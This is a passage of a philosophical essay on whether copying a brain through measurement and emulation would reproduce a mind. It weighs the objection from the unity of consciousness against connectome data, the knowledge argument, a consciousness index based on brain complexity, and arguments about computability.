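# Can a mind be captured by measuring and copying a brain? The objection from the unity of the mind

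## The argument and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces the inner workings of a brain. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil hope to go further and build a machine that carries on a particular person's mind after the body has died. The objection from the unity of the mind is a philosophical argument against that hope, and against the broader idea that copying what scientists can measure in a brain would also copy the mind. People who make the objection can grant that neuroscientists may measure everything there is to measure and that engineers may rebuild all of it in silicon. But they hold that a mind is a single whole that cannot be formed by putting separate items together.

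People are already trying to measure and rebuild brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists in a new Stanford initiative plan to gather data over five years to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though questions remain about how feasible or useful the twin would be.

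Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron that receives enough excitation fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike affects other neurons across synapses, the junctions where one cell passes signals to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method in which researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, then slice and image the dead brain to obtain a connectome, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. Modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses and adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings.

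All of this ends up in a computer as bits. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* (Timpson 2006) defines a bit as a physical object that can occupy one of two stable states, labelled 0 and 1. The word also means a unit of information. A computer can easily copy a bit by reading its value and setting another object to the same value.

Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by reproducing their inner causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches the outputs by any means is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The objection has to work against emulations,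 because the builders themselves do not mistake the diary model for a copy of its author.

The objection mostly concerns one part of the mind, consciousness, which means having experiences. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2026) defines it largely through examples, such as feeling the sting of a pinch on the back of your hand or silently humming a tune. There is something it is like to have these experiences, but nothing it is like to undergo the early visual processing that works out an object's shape from the light on the retina, although that processing is mental too. The subject is whatever has the experience. The unity of consciousness is the fact that a subject has its experiences at a given time together and not merely side by side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) opens with the example of Mary, a driver who waits at a red light, feels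 the warm steering wheel and hears a song on the radio. There is something it is like for her to have all these experiences at once.

### Four premises

The objection can now go into numbered steps.

1. Science measures a brain as many separate quantities.
2. A machine can reproduce any such set of quantities, together with the rules that link them.
3. A mind is one thing, not a set of such items.
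4. Nobody can measure or copy item by item what is one in this way.

So a machine that reproduces everything measurable in a brain need not have that brain's mind.

People who build brain models accept premises 1 and 2, or at least work as if they were true. They disagree about which quantities matter, such as whether a model needs only neurons and synapses or also hormones, non-neuronal cells or individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. They take no position on premises 3 and 4, which come from the objector, and in their preface they set aside consciousness and the preservation of personality.

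The objection therefore differs from the complaint that minds are not computable, which is an attack on premise 2. Selmer Bringsjord, a computer scientist, made that complaint in a podcast transcribed in Mind Matters' *Why Our Minds Can't Really Be Uploaded to Computers*. His main example of something no machine could do was mathematical discovery. Machines now make mathematical discoveries, but this does not weaken the argument from unity.

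In the conclusion, "need not" means only that copying the measurable brain does not guarantee the mind. This is weaker than the claim that no machine could have a mind, but it still does not quite follow from the premises as they stand. Even if nobody can copy a mind item by item, the mind might appear whenever somebody copies the brain that way, just as a copied statue casts a shadow in the sun although the sculptor never worked on the shadow. To close the gap, the objector needs a stronger version of premise 4, under which copying everything a mind depends on could still fail to produce the mind. I suspect most readers will disagree about whether anybody is justified in assuming this stronger premise.

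How serious the gap looks depends on what one takes a mind to be. Physicalism, called materialism in older texts, is the view that minds are wholly physical or fixed by physical facts. Dualism is the view that minds, or some of their properties, are not physical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists hold that something is a mental state of a given kind because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. For them, an emulation that preserves all the relevant roles also has the mental states, so the conclusion is false.

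Identity theorists hold that experiences are brain processes and do not merely accompany them. U.T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J.J.C. Smart proposed a version in the late 1950s and early 1960s that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* calls type identity, in which kinds of mental state are kinds of brain state. An identity theorist can accept the objector's conclusion without appealing to the unity of the mind, because a silicon machine may contain no brain processes. A dualist can reject the conclusion by supposing that a law of nature attaches a mind to anything organised like a brain. The conclusion alone therefore does not decide between physicalism and dualism.

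### Unmeasurable, without parts, impossible to duplicate

Defenders of the objection often conflate the claims that a mind cannot be measured, that it has no parts, and that it cannot be duplicated. In the introduction to *Digital immortality is a metaphysical mirage* (2025), William Egginton, a humanities professor at Johns Hopkins, moves directly from the claim that nobody can truly know a mind to the claim that nobody can copy one. In a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Consciousness Can’t Be Uploaded as AI?* (2025), he also argues that what is unique about a person is the ego that ties experiences together over time, and that this unity is "by definition, non-transferable". But a melody is also unified over time and can be copied, so being unified does not by definition make something non-transferable.

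A melody is more than a collection of notes. A collection exists however its members are arranged, whereas a structure is a whole that exists only while its parts stand in certain relations. A melody is a structure, so shuffling its notes destroys it even though every note survives. Yet anyone who copies each note, with its length and its place in the order, has copied the melody. A whole can therefore be more than its parts taken singly and still be copied piece by piece. The objector may reply that a mind is not that sort of whole because it is simple, in the technical sense of having no parts. That is a much stronger claim than the claim that experiences come together, and it needs its own defence.

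By contrast, an unknown quantum state is both "unmeasurable" and "impossible to duplicate". The polarisation of a single photon is entirely physical, but no device can reliably copy it without some prior knowledge of the state, a result physicists call the no-cloning theorem. Timpson shows that the impossibility of copying the state is equivalent to the impossibility of finding it out by measurement. But nothing follows about souls or a lack of parts, since the theorem also applies to systems of many particles.

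Some writers have built theories of mind on this possibility. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the mind-brain problem* (2020) proposes that no-cloning prevents the self from being duplicated. Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues on other grounds that nobody can duplicate a conscious state, while assuming that conscious states depend on physical ones. Either proposal may be wrong about brains, but both are coherent, and neither has to treat minds as simple or immaterial to conclude that they can't be copied.

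The other two claims also do not follow from a lack of parts. Electrons have no parts, as far as physicists know, yet physicists measure their charge and find every electron exactly like every other. Copying also does not always require measurement. A key-cutting machine can trace the edge of a key and cut a duplicate without anyone recording its dimensions.

The word "duplicate" is also ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* illustrates qualitative identity with two poodles, which share more properties than a poodle and a Great Dane do. However alike the poodles become, there are still two of them. A duplicate is therefore a second thing with the same properties as the original, rather than the original itself.

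Some popular arguments against uploading depend on missing this distinction. In the Mind Matters article, Denyse O'Leary observes that nobody alive today could have been born in Ming dynasty China, since whoever was born there was someone else. She infers that people cannot transfer themselves into computers. Her point about being the same person leaves open whether the machine would have a mind exactly like the original's. If it did, that would be enough to refute the claim that minds cannot be duplicated.

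### Two recent defences

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Unity of Consciousness* (February 2026), the philosopher William Vallicella argues that the unity of consciousness is an obstacle to conscious AI. He starts from a man sitting before a fire who sees the flames, feels the heat, smells the smoke and hears the logs crackle, all in one consciousness of one fire. These sensations do not come together in the eyes or the nostrils. Vallicella argues that they cannot come together in the brain either, because any portion of the brain, however small, has parts lying outside one another. That makes it complex, while the unity of consciousness is simple, so he concludes that no portion of the brain can be what unifies consciousness.

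A second example extends the point to experience over time. Vallicella is enjoying an Arizona sunset when a smoke detector goes off. The noise is painful, and so is the change from pleasure to pain. He must therefore be aware of the change itself, which requires more than a pleasant state followed by a painful one. From this he infers a self that lasts through both states and is not just a bundle of them. He leaves open whether this self is an immaterial soul. He needs only the conclusion that no material system can be conscious, which implies that no computer can be.

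This reasoning counts against brains as much as against computers, since both have parts outside parts. If human beings are nevertheless conscious, then consciousness somehow accompanies a material thing that, on Vallicella's account, could not be conscious by itself, and he needs to explain why it could not accompany a machine in the same way. He recognizes this possibility, and near the end he asks whether consciousness might emerge from matter without being material. He also asks whether a panpsychist, someone who thinks mind is present throughout nature, could accept conscious AI. He concedes that philosophy has few if any arguments that compel assent, and wonders whether his own are among them. He concludes more modestly that the claim that AI systems are conscious is easy to doubt and reasonable to reject.

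Schwitzgebel also questions how anyone could know that consciousness has to be unified. He lists unity among ten features that a reasonable theorist might think essential to consciousness, and argues that neither introspection nor conceptual analysis can establish which of them are. Unity might be peculiar to animals like us. This doubt weakens a general case against conscious machines more than it weakens the objection to copying, because that objection concerns a human brain. In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs (2015) challenges the objection more directly, defending the possibility that a whole is conscious in virtue of its parts' consciousness and the relations among them.

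The best-known popular version is *The Immortal Mind* (2025), by the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor and O'Leary. In Mind Matters' *Does Neuroscience Show That We Are Mere Biological Machines?* (2025), O'Leary restates its central claim that the soul is "an indivisible immaterial unity" and cannot disintegrate because nothing ever integrated it. Egnor compares the soul to the number 8, which has no location and cannot fall to pieces. Egnor and O'Leary infer from the unity of experience that an immaterial thing has that experience, a step Vallicella would not take.

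Egnor and Vallicella also apply the objection to different parts of the mind. Egnor argues from surgery and seizures, and reports that stimulating the brain evokes movement, sensation, memory and emotion but never reason or free will. He concludes that only reason and free will are immaterial, and he accepts that cutting the brain in half divides perception. Vallicella, however, finds an indivisible unity in perception, using the example of the sight, heat and smell of a fire. If Egnor is right, a copied brain might keep a person's sensations, memories and feelings, and the objection would apply to much less of the mind than its name suggests.

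## What measuring a brain captures and what it may leave out

Neuroscientists are still a long way from measuring a brain completely, though the objection assumes for the sake of argument that they can. To emulate a brain, they need to know what its neurons do from moment to moment, which neurons connect to which, and which molecules are at the connections. No single method measures all of this, so researchers record activity in a living brain and map its wiring after death.

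### Activity, wiring and molecules

Neurons fire only in living tissue, and every method of recording them is limited in coverage, speed, duration or resolution. Thin electrode probes record individual spikes to within a millisecond, but only from the hundreds or few thousand neurons nearby. In calcium imaging, researchers give neurons a protein that glows when calcium flows in, as it does when a neuron fires. A microscope can then film up to a million neurons at once in a mouse, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 readings a second, too slow to separate individual spikes. Voltage imaging films the electrical change itself and has recently reached tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish, but only for short periods. Hospital scanners cover a whole human brain but cannot pick out single neurons.

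Synapses are too small for any of these methods. To see them, technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The process destroys the brain, but dead tissue doesn't move and can be stored for years, while a recording has to capture a living animal's brain activity as it happens, without harming the animal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain is difficult but possible, and expect that recording all its activity will remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future.

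The table shows how far both kinds of work had come by September 2025. Its neuron counts come from the web edition of the same survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once in a living animal | Wiring mapped down to synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | about half | about ten datasets |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
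| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | tens of thousands of neurons | a female brain and a male central nervous system |
| Mouse | about 70 million | about 1 million neurons | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | tiny samples, in clinical settings | about 1 cubic millimetre of cortex |

Even the figures for the worm and the fish overstate what has been captured, because the recordings mostly miss single spikes and last minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues count a recording as whole-brain if it captures more than 90% of the neurons at once. Nobody has made such a recording that resolves single neurons and single spikes in any organism, including a worm with 300 neurons. The human wiring sample is 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

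Molecules are even harder to measure. An electron microscope shows very little about which chemical a neuron releases, which receptors receive it or which ion channels line the cell, yet these determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. A newer technique, expansion microscopy, swells dead tissue until synapses and labelled proteins are visible together under a light microscope. Sensors that work in living brains exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of signalling chemicals.

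This gap matters because wiring alone can mislead. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and co-workers activated worm neurons with light and recorded how other neurons responded, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring map predicted, because some pass between cells outside the synapses.

A map of a species' wiring is not enough to copy a particular individual, because as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms, even those of the same age and sex. The builder would need to measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, datasets that combine even activity and wiring from one animal are exceptionally rare.

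### The bill for a human brain

Mapping the wiring of a brain has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a wiring map of a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons, would cost $8.6 trillion. For the map to cost $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to a little over one cent.

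The $8.6 trillion estimate is probably too low for current methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricately branched than those of a baby fish and therefore take more checking. The images would also fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The money would pay for a map of the wiring but no record of the brain's activity.

Work from 2026 has changed how people use wiring maps more than what they can measure. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from an untrained model built on a fly's connectome. That connectome includes predictions of which transmitter each neuron uses, so part of its chemistry is inferred. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator that can handle 100 trillion synapses, but no human wiring map exists to load into it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) estimates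 that a model based on a primate's connectome is about ten years away, and adds that a map does not produce behaviour by itself.

Researchers have made little progress toward reading a brain without destroying it. *A Functional Preservation Score for Auditing Connectome Operations* (November 2026) concludes that none of the recording and mapping methods it discusses can do this at the level of synapses. These methods include a wireless implant with 65,536 electrodes that records from the brain's surface.

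### Would a complete record leave anything out?

These are all obstacles of cost and technique, and somebody may overcome them. Suppose a future laboratory has a complete physical record of a living person's brain. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) argued that such a record would still omit some facts about the person's experience. His term "physical information" covers everything in physics, chemistry and biology, as well as the functional role of every brain state.

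Jackson first imagines Fred, who sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Fred sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps, and if somebody shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he sorts them into the same heaps again once the blindfold is off. Scientists find that his eyes and nerves separate two bands of red light. They can learn everything about his cones, brain and behaviour and still not know what the extra colour looks like.

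His better-known example is Mary (not the driver at the red light), a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen she learns every physical fact about colour vision. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the argument, sets it out in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003) roughly as follows.

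1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. She does not know all the facts, because she does not know what it is like to see red.
3. So the physical facts are not all the facts.

Philosophers call this the knowledge argument. If it works, it supports the claim that measurement leaves out part of a mind. But it doesn't depend on the mind's unity, because its premises don't require a mind to be a single whole or to lack parts. It would work just as well if Mary were replaced by a creature whose whole mental life was one patch of red.

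The argument also gives little support to the claim that nobody can copy a mind. In Jackson's story, scientists might alter everyone's physiology to match Fred's, or transplant his optical system into somebody else after his death, and Jackson expects the recipients to see the new colour. He assumes that reproducing the right physical arrangement reproduces the experience, even though no description of the arrangement conveys what the experience is like. Chalmers likewise thinks that a physical system with the right properties inevitably has the corresponding experiences, at least under our world's laws of nature. On their view, a mind could be impossible to capture in a physical description but still possible to duplicate. This applies to a brain rebuilt in the same materials, but extending it to a silicon machine would need a further argument.

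Jackson distinguishes his complaint from the more familiar one that nobody can know another person from the inside. Fred knows that he himself is seeing the colour, and nobody else can know that in the way he does, however much they learn about him. Jackson argues that physicalists and their opponents should both accept this, since it follows from the fact that other people are not Fred. Jackson's own complaint is about a property of Fred's experience that other people could come to know by having such an experience themselves. Much of the appeal of Egginton's remark that nobody can truly know a mind comes from the more familiar complaint, which poses no special problem for physics.

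### The argument from structure

A related argument starts from how physics describes things. Physicists describe an electron's charge by how the electron pushes and pulls on other charged things, and its mass by how it responds to forces. They describe those other things in the same way. Bertrand Russell pointed this out in the 1920s, and a blog post, *Chalmers* (2017), quotes Chalmers making the same point, that physics describes its basic entities only by their relations to one another and leaves out their intrinsic nature. A brain record also describes only relations, since it consists of positions, connections, strengths and times.

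Chalmers bases an argument against physicalism on this. He uses "structure" to mean any arrangement in space and time, and "function" to mean the causal role something plays in producing behaviour.

1. A physical account of something can explain its structure and its function, but nothing more.
2. Someone who has explained all the structure and function in a brain has not yet explained why it is conscious.
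3. So no physical account can explain consciousness.

To reach the conclusion that consciousness is not physical, he notes, one has to add that whatever physics cannot explain is not itself physical.

The case for premise 2 rests on a contrast between explaining what a system can do and explaining experience. Scientists can fully explain abilities such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on one's own states or controlling one's movements by finding the mechanisms responsible. Experience seems different, because someone who knows how every such ability works can still ask why anything is felt when those abilities are used.

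Premise 1 depends on what counts as structure. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, describes a dispute over a closely related premise, Chalmers's claim that nobody can deduce any truth about consciousness from purely structural truths. Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but elsewhere he defines spatial and temporal terms by their role in causing experiences of space and time. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers object that this makes the premise trivially false, since some structural truths would then involve experience by definition. Roelofs thinks a small change to the premise repairs it. The dispute shows that the claim that physics gives only structure needs a careful definition of structure, but it does not refute the argument.

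Even if both premises are true, the argument doesn't establish anything specific about unity. Being had together is a relation among experiences, so if a science of relations can capture anything about the mind, it might capture unity more readily than the look of red. An objector who relies on this argument should explain why a physical description would leave out the togetherness of experiences, and not just their quality.

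### New abilities, new concepts or a mistake

Physicalists who reject this argument have to explain what happens to Mary when she leaves the room. One proposal is that she gains abilities but no new information. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight. On this view, she is like someone who has read every book about swimming and then gets into the water, gaining a skill but not learning a fact that physics left out.

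*Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* argues that the hypothesis gets the order wrong. Mary can imagine red because she now knows what red is like, so her new abilities depend on that knowledge. Listing the abilities therefore leaves open whether she has also learned a fact. This criticism seems fair, since it is hard to say what Mary would be able to remember if seeing red had taught her nothing.

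Other physicalists concede that Mary learns something but deny that she learns a new fact. Somebody may know that Mark Twain wrote a novel and later discover that Samuel Clemens wrote it. They learn something, but it concerns the same author and the same act of writing. Similarly, Mary may have known all about a certain brain state in scientific terms and now think of that state through a concept that only people who have had the experience possess. Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill (2019), in *Notes to Qualia*, call this the "New Knowledge/Old Fact" view and treat it as one version of a broader strategy that appeals to such concepts.

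The reply also answers the argument from structure, because it allows that we may never be able to explain experience in physical terms even if experience is physical. Its weak point is the comparison with Twain and Clemens. A person who knew every fact about the author's life could work out that the two names belong to one man, but Mary knows every physical fact and apparently still cannot work out what red is like. Defenders have to explain why concepts of experience are isolated from physical concepts in this way, preferably by showing how brains form concepts.

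Illusionists hold that experience seems to have special qualities beyond anything physical but does not really have them. They try to explain why brains produce such a strong impression that it does. If they are right, the complete record of the brain omits nothing, because it includes the processes that create this impression. Many people find illusionism unbelievable because they think a pain that seems to hurt does hurt. Illusionism would also cast doubt on the objection's earlier premise that a mind is one indivisible whole, because the same processes might produce that impression.

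Jackson later changed his mind. In *Postscript on Qualia* he calls the intuition that Mary learns something new about the world "strong but mistaken". He now thinks that sensory experience seems to give information about the intrinsic nature of things but does not, so people mistake it for information about something more than the physical. This is close to illusionism, although Jackson does not say there that nobody has experiences. He still has some sympathy for the premise about structure. He takes seriously the possibility that we learn from science mostly how things are related and little about what they are in themselves, though he hopes it is false.

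No reply has ended the debate, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists non-physicalist responses alongside the physicalist ones. The outcome matters less for copying than one might expect. A complete record omits facts only if the replies fail, and even then a copy made from it could still have the experiences those facts are about, as the people with Fred's eyes do.

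### Measuring consciousness itself

Doctors cannot wait for philosophers to agree before judging whether a particular patient is conscious. They usually test for consciousness by asking the patient to respond. This fails with locked-in patients, who are aware but can move little more than their eyes. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* points out that it also fails with patients who are conscious but have lost the hearing, attention or language that a test requires.

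Casali and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, proposed the perturbational complexity index (PCI), a measure of consciousness that needs no response from the patient. They started from the premises that each experience differs from a vast number of others a person could have, and that each is integrated, meaning it cannot be divided into independent components. They reasoned that a conscious brain should therefore respond to a disturbance with activity that is both widespread and varied.

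The test stimulates the brain with a magnetic pulse and measures how complex the electrical response is. A coil held against the head carries a strong current for a few hundred microseconds. The resulting magnetic pulse passes through the skull and induces an electric field in a small area of brain beneath the coil, mostly near the surface (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, 2026). Electrodes on the scalp, 60 of them in Casali and colleagues' work, record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse, typically more than a hundred times, and average the results.

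Software then estimates where in the cortex the currents arose. It fills in a grid with one row for each location and one column for each moment, entering a 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and a 0 everywhere else. A compression algorithm of the kind behind zip files measures how many distinct patterns the grid contains. To make grids comparable, the researchers adjust the result for the grid's entropy,

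H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of 1s. Without this correction, a grid with hardly any 1s would score low simply for being nearly empty. The final number is close to 0 for a very repetitive grid and close to 1 for a random one.

A low score can arise in two ways. If the areas of the cortex have stopped interacting, the echo stays near the coil and fills little of the grid. If they all respond in the same way, the echo spreads but compresses to almost nothing. Casali and colleagues observed both in one sleeper, whose brain gave a brief local response to a weak pulse and a large uniform wave to a strong one. The scores were 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.51 when the same person was awake.

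Across 32 healthy people who were awake, the index ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. In people in dreamless sleep or under one of three anaesthetics, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Six people under light sedation fell in between, at 0.34 to 0.42. Two locked-in patients, who could communicate only with their eyes at the bedside, scored between 0.51 and 0.62, within the range for healthy people who were awake.

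### How researchers chose the cutoff

To use the index on a patient, a doctor needs to know which score separates consciousness from unconsciousness. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) looked for that score in 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. The conscious conditions included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, a drug under which people lie unresponsive but may have vivid hallucinations. The best cutoff, 0.31, classified all 150 people correctly.

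The perfect result is less impressive because the cutoff was set using the same people. Casarotto and colleagues gave the cutoff a harder test by applying it to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show occasional but definite signs of purposeful behaviour, 36 (94.7%) scored above the cutoff. Of 43 in a vegetative state, who are awake but make only reflex movements, 9 also scored above it.

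A group in Moscow later repeated the test on 24 new patients, using the same equipment and cutoff. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found high scores in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 who showed only reflexes. The analysts did not know the diagnoses, but one of them, Silvia Casarotto, had led the earlier study, so the replication was not entirely independent.

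It is unclear whether the high scores among apparently vegetative patients reflect consciousness that doctors had missed or false positives, and the patients cannot report whether they were conscious. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four such patients. One had progressed to a minimally conscious state and two had not improved. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and even a recovery would not prove that the patient had been conscious on the day of the test.

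### What the index concedes to the objector

Researchers trust the index in silent patients because it agreed with what people in the benchmark group said about themselves. Without those reports, they could not interpret a value of 0.31. Reports can also miss experiences, since a person who had an experience under anaesthesia and forgot it would count as unconscious. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, which deals with dreaming under sedation, still says that there is no established way to measure objectively whether someone is conscious.

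The objector is therefore right that nobody measures consciousness directly from a brain. PCI measures electrical activity, and researchers rely on people's reports to connect that activity to experience. The index also doesn't show what anyone is experiencing. Someone looking at a sunset and someone with a toothache might both score 0.55, and Mary could calculate her own index in the black-and-white room without learning what red looks like.

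But an indirect measurement is still a measurement. People could tell hot from cold long before there were thermometers, and they judged the earliest ones partly by whether the readings agreed with what they felt. Temperature can still be studied scientifically. The comparison is too favorable to PCI, though, because physicists later discovered what temperature is and can use that theory to decide when to trust a thermometer over touch. Consciousness researchers have no theory with comparable support, so when PCI and a bedside examination disagree, they cannot yet say which is wrong.

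A bigger problem for the objector is that the successful measure was designed around unity. Casali and colleagues report that earlier indices, which tracked either how integrated brain activity was or how varied it was, did not reliably assess consciousness in individual patients. PCI, which is high only when activity is both integrated and varied, did much better. It also stays high in dreams and under ketamine, when people do not respond but often have vivid experiences. *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness* notes that researchers have taken this as evidence that the index tracks experience and not just responsiveness. So the integration that goes with consciousness appears to leave a physical trace that instruments can detect.

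An objector such as Vallicella can accept all this and reply that PCI measures only the bodily conditions under which a unified mind is present. The data don't rule that out. But this reply weakens the claim that a unified mind cannot be measured. The claim now means only that a unified mind has to be measured indirectly, as many things in science are.

PCI would not help anyone check whether an emulation was conscious. Researchers set its cutoff using scalp electrode recordings from people whose testimony they had reason to believe. Someone could apply a virtual pulse to an emulated cortex and compress the response, and a faithful emulation should produce the same score and the same reports as the original brain. But both would follow from how accurately the builders had copied the brain's activity, so neither would be independent evidence that the machine had any experiences.

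## Whether a machine can reproduce whatever is measured

Premise 2 of the objection is the concession that a machine can reproduce any set of quantities scientists measure in a brain, and the rules that link them. The argument for this premise began with a mathematical result about simplified neurons and later expanded to cover every physical system.

### From neurons to logic

A neuron either fires or does not, much as a statement is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, used this likeness to describe networks of neurons in the language of logic. They also showed that for any logical expression meeting certain conditions, there is a network that behaves as the expression describes. Other biophysicists were already studying neural networks mathematically, but according to Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational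 Theory of Mind and Brain*, McCulloch and Pitts were the first to use logic and computation to understand neural activity, and through it the mind.

In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described model neurons as building blocks for automata. Each has excitatory and inhibitory inputs and a threshold of 1 or 2. It fires, after a fixed delay, if at least that many excitatory inputs are active at once and no inhibitory input is. A neuron with threshold 2 and two excitatory inputs, A and B, computes "A and B". If the threshold is 1, it computes "A or B", or "A and not B" if B is inhibitory. With enough of these neurons, and one input left permanently on, an engineer can build a network that implements any finite table listing an output for every pattern of inputs.

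Von Neumann concluded that a finite network can realise "anything that can be exhaustively and unambiguously described". He was answering people who claimed that no mechanism could have certain abilities of the nervous system. He replied that a network could have any such ability that they could specify completely.

This also means that if no machine could realise some behaviour, nobody could describe that behaviour completely. So nobody could completely describe a mind that no machine could realise.

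Taken literally, von Neumann's remark is too broad. Alan Turing had already shown in 1936 that no computer can solve some well-defined mathematical problems, such as working out in every case whether a program will eventually stop. This exception gives the objector little help, because a person lives for a limited time and can distinguish only a limited number of inputs, so a finite table could in principle cover everything that person might do. A more important limit is that the result concerns only behaviour. Somebody who thinks that no description captures the look of red, as Jackson once did, can accept the result without changing their mind.

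Von Neumann himself doubted that anybody could write out a full description of what a brain does. His example was recognising triangles. It is easy to say how a machine might recognise one with straight sides, and then to add triangles with curved sides, gaps in their outlines, or only some shading to suggest them. But the list keeps growing, and recognising triangles is a tiny part of our general ability to see one shape as like another. He suspected that the simplest description of that ability might be the wiring of the visual brain. This suits people who want to emulate brains, since they plan to copy the wiring and don't need a description in words.

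### Deutsch's principle

Von Neumann treated the nervous system as purely digital, although he knew this was a simplification. The chemistry of the blood varies continuously, and so does a neuron's response to stimulation too weak to make it fire. Defending premise 2 for real brains requires a claim about physics in general.

The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed the principle that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every physical system that people could actually produce and experiment on. A machine working by finite means proceeds in steps, and only a finite part of it changes at each step, according to a rule that can be stated finitely. A simulation is perfect if every possible experiment on the machine would give the same results, with the same probabilities,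 as the matching experiment on the system.

An ordinary digital computer cannot meet this standard for systems governed by classical physics, the physics that preceded quantum theory. Classical quantities vary continuously, so a classical system has more possible states than a computer has possible finite inputs, and the computer can only approximate it. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any realistic system with a finite-dimensional state space, meaning a system with only a limited number of states that can be told apart with certainty.

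Brains probably satisfy this condition. Deutsch cites a result from the physics of black holes, by which the number of distinguishable states inside a surface of area A is at most

N = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG),

where c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere 10 centimetres in radius, large enough to hold a brain, this comes to somewhat more than 10⁶⁸ bits. Nobody could build a memory of that size, but the number is finite.

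Deutsch leaves open whether his principle is true. He regards it as an empirical claim, like the laws of thermodynamics, and physicists would have to give it up if a well-tested theory contradicted it. Premise 2 is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about physics rather than a truth of logic. Even if the principle is true, it guarantees only that a suitable program exists. To copy a particular person, somebody would still have to find the program and starting state that match that person's brain.

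### Three kinds of copy

Deutsch's perfect simulation only has to match a system's outputs, by any method. An emulation must also reproduce the inner causes of those outputs. A physical duplicate is a second brain made of the same kinds of matter in the same arrangement. It would weigh as much as the original and need the same supply of blood, whereas an emulation would share only the original's causal organisation.

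The language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation, and a limited one. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute its failures to the diary, which contains far too little information to work out the state of the brain behind it. Many different brains could have produced the same pages, and better engineering cannot recover the missing information. An emulation can be inaccurate too. They treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so a model might have the right kinds of parts and still predict a brain's activity badly.

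### Errors that double

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist, came across this in 1961 when he restarted a weather simulation with rounded numbers from a printout and got completely different weather. If brains are chaotic too, a copy that starts very slightly wrong will soon behave differently from the original.

A simple rule called the doubling map shows how fast this happens. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, keep only the part after the decimal point, and repeat. Suppose a computer stores the first number with an error of 10⁻¹⁶, about the precision of standard arithmetic. The error doubles at each step, so after n steps it is

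2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁶.

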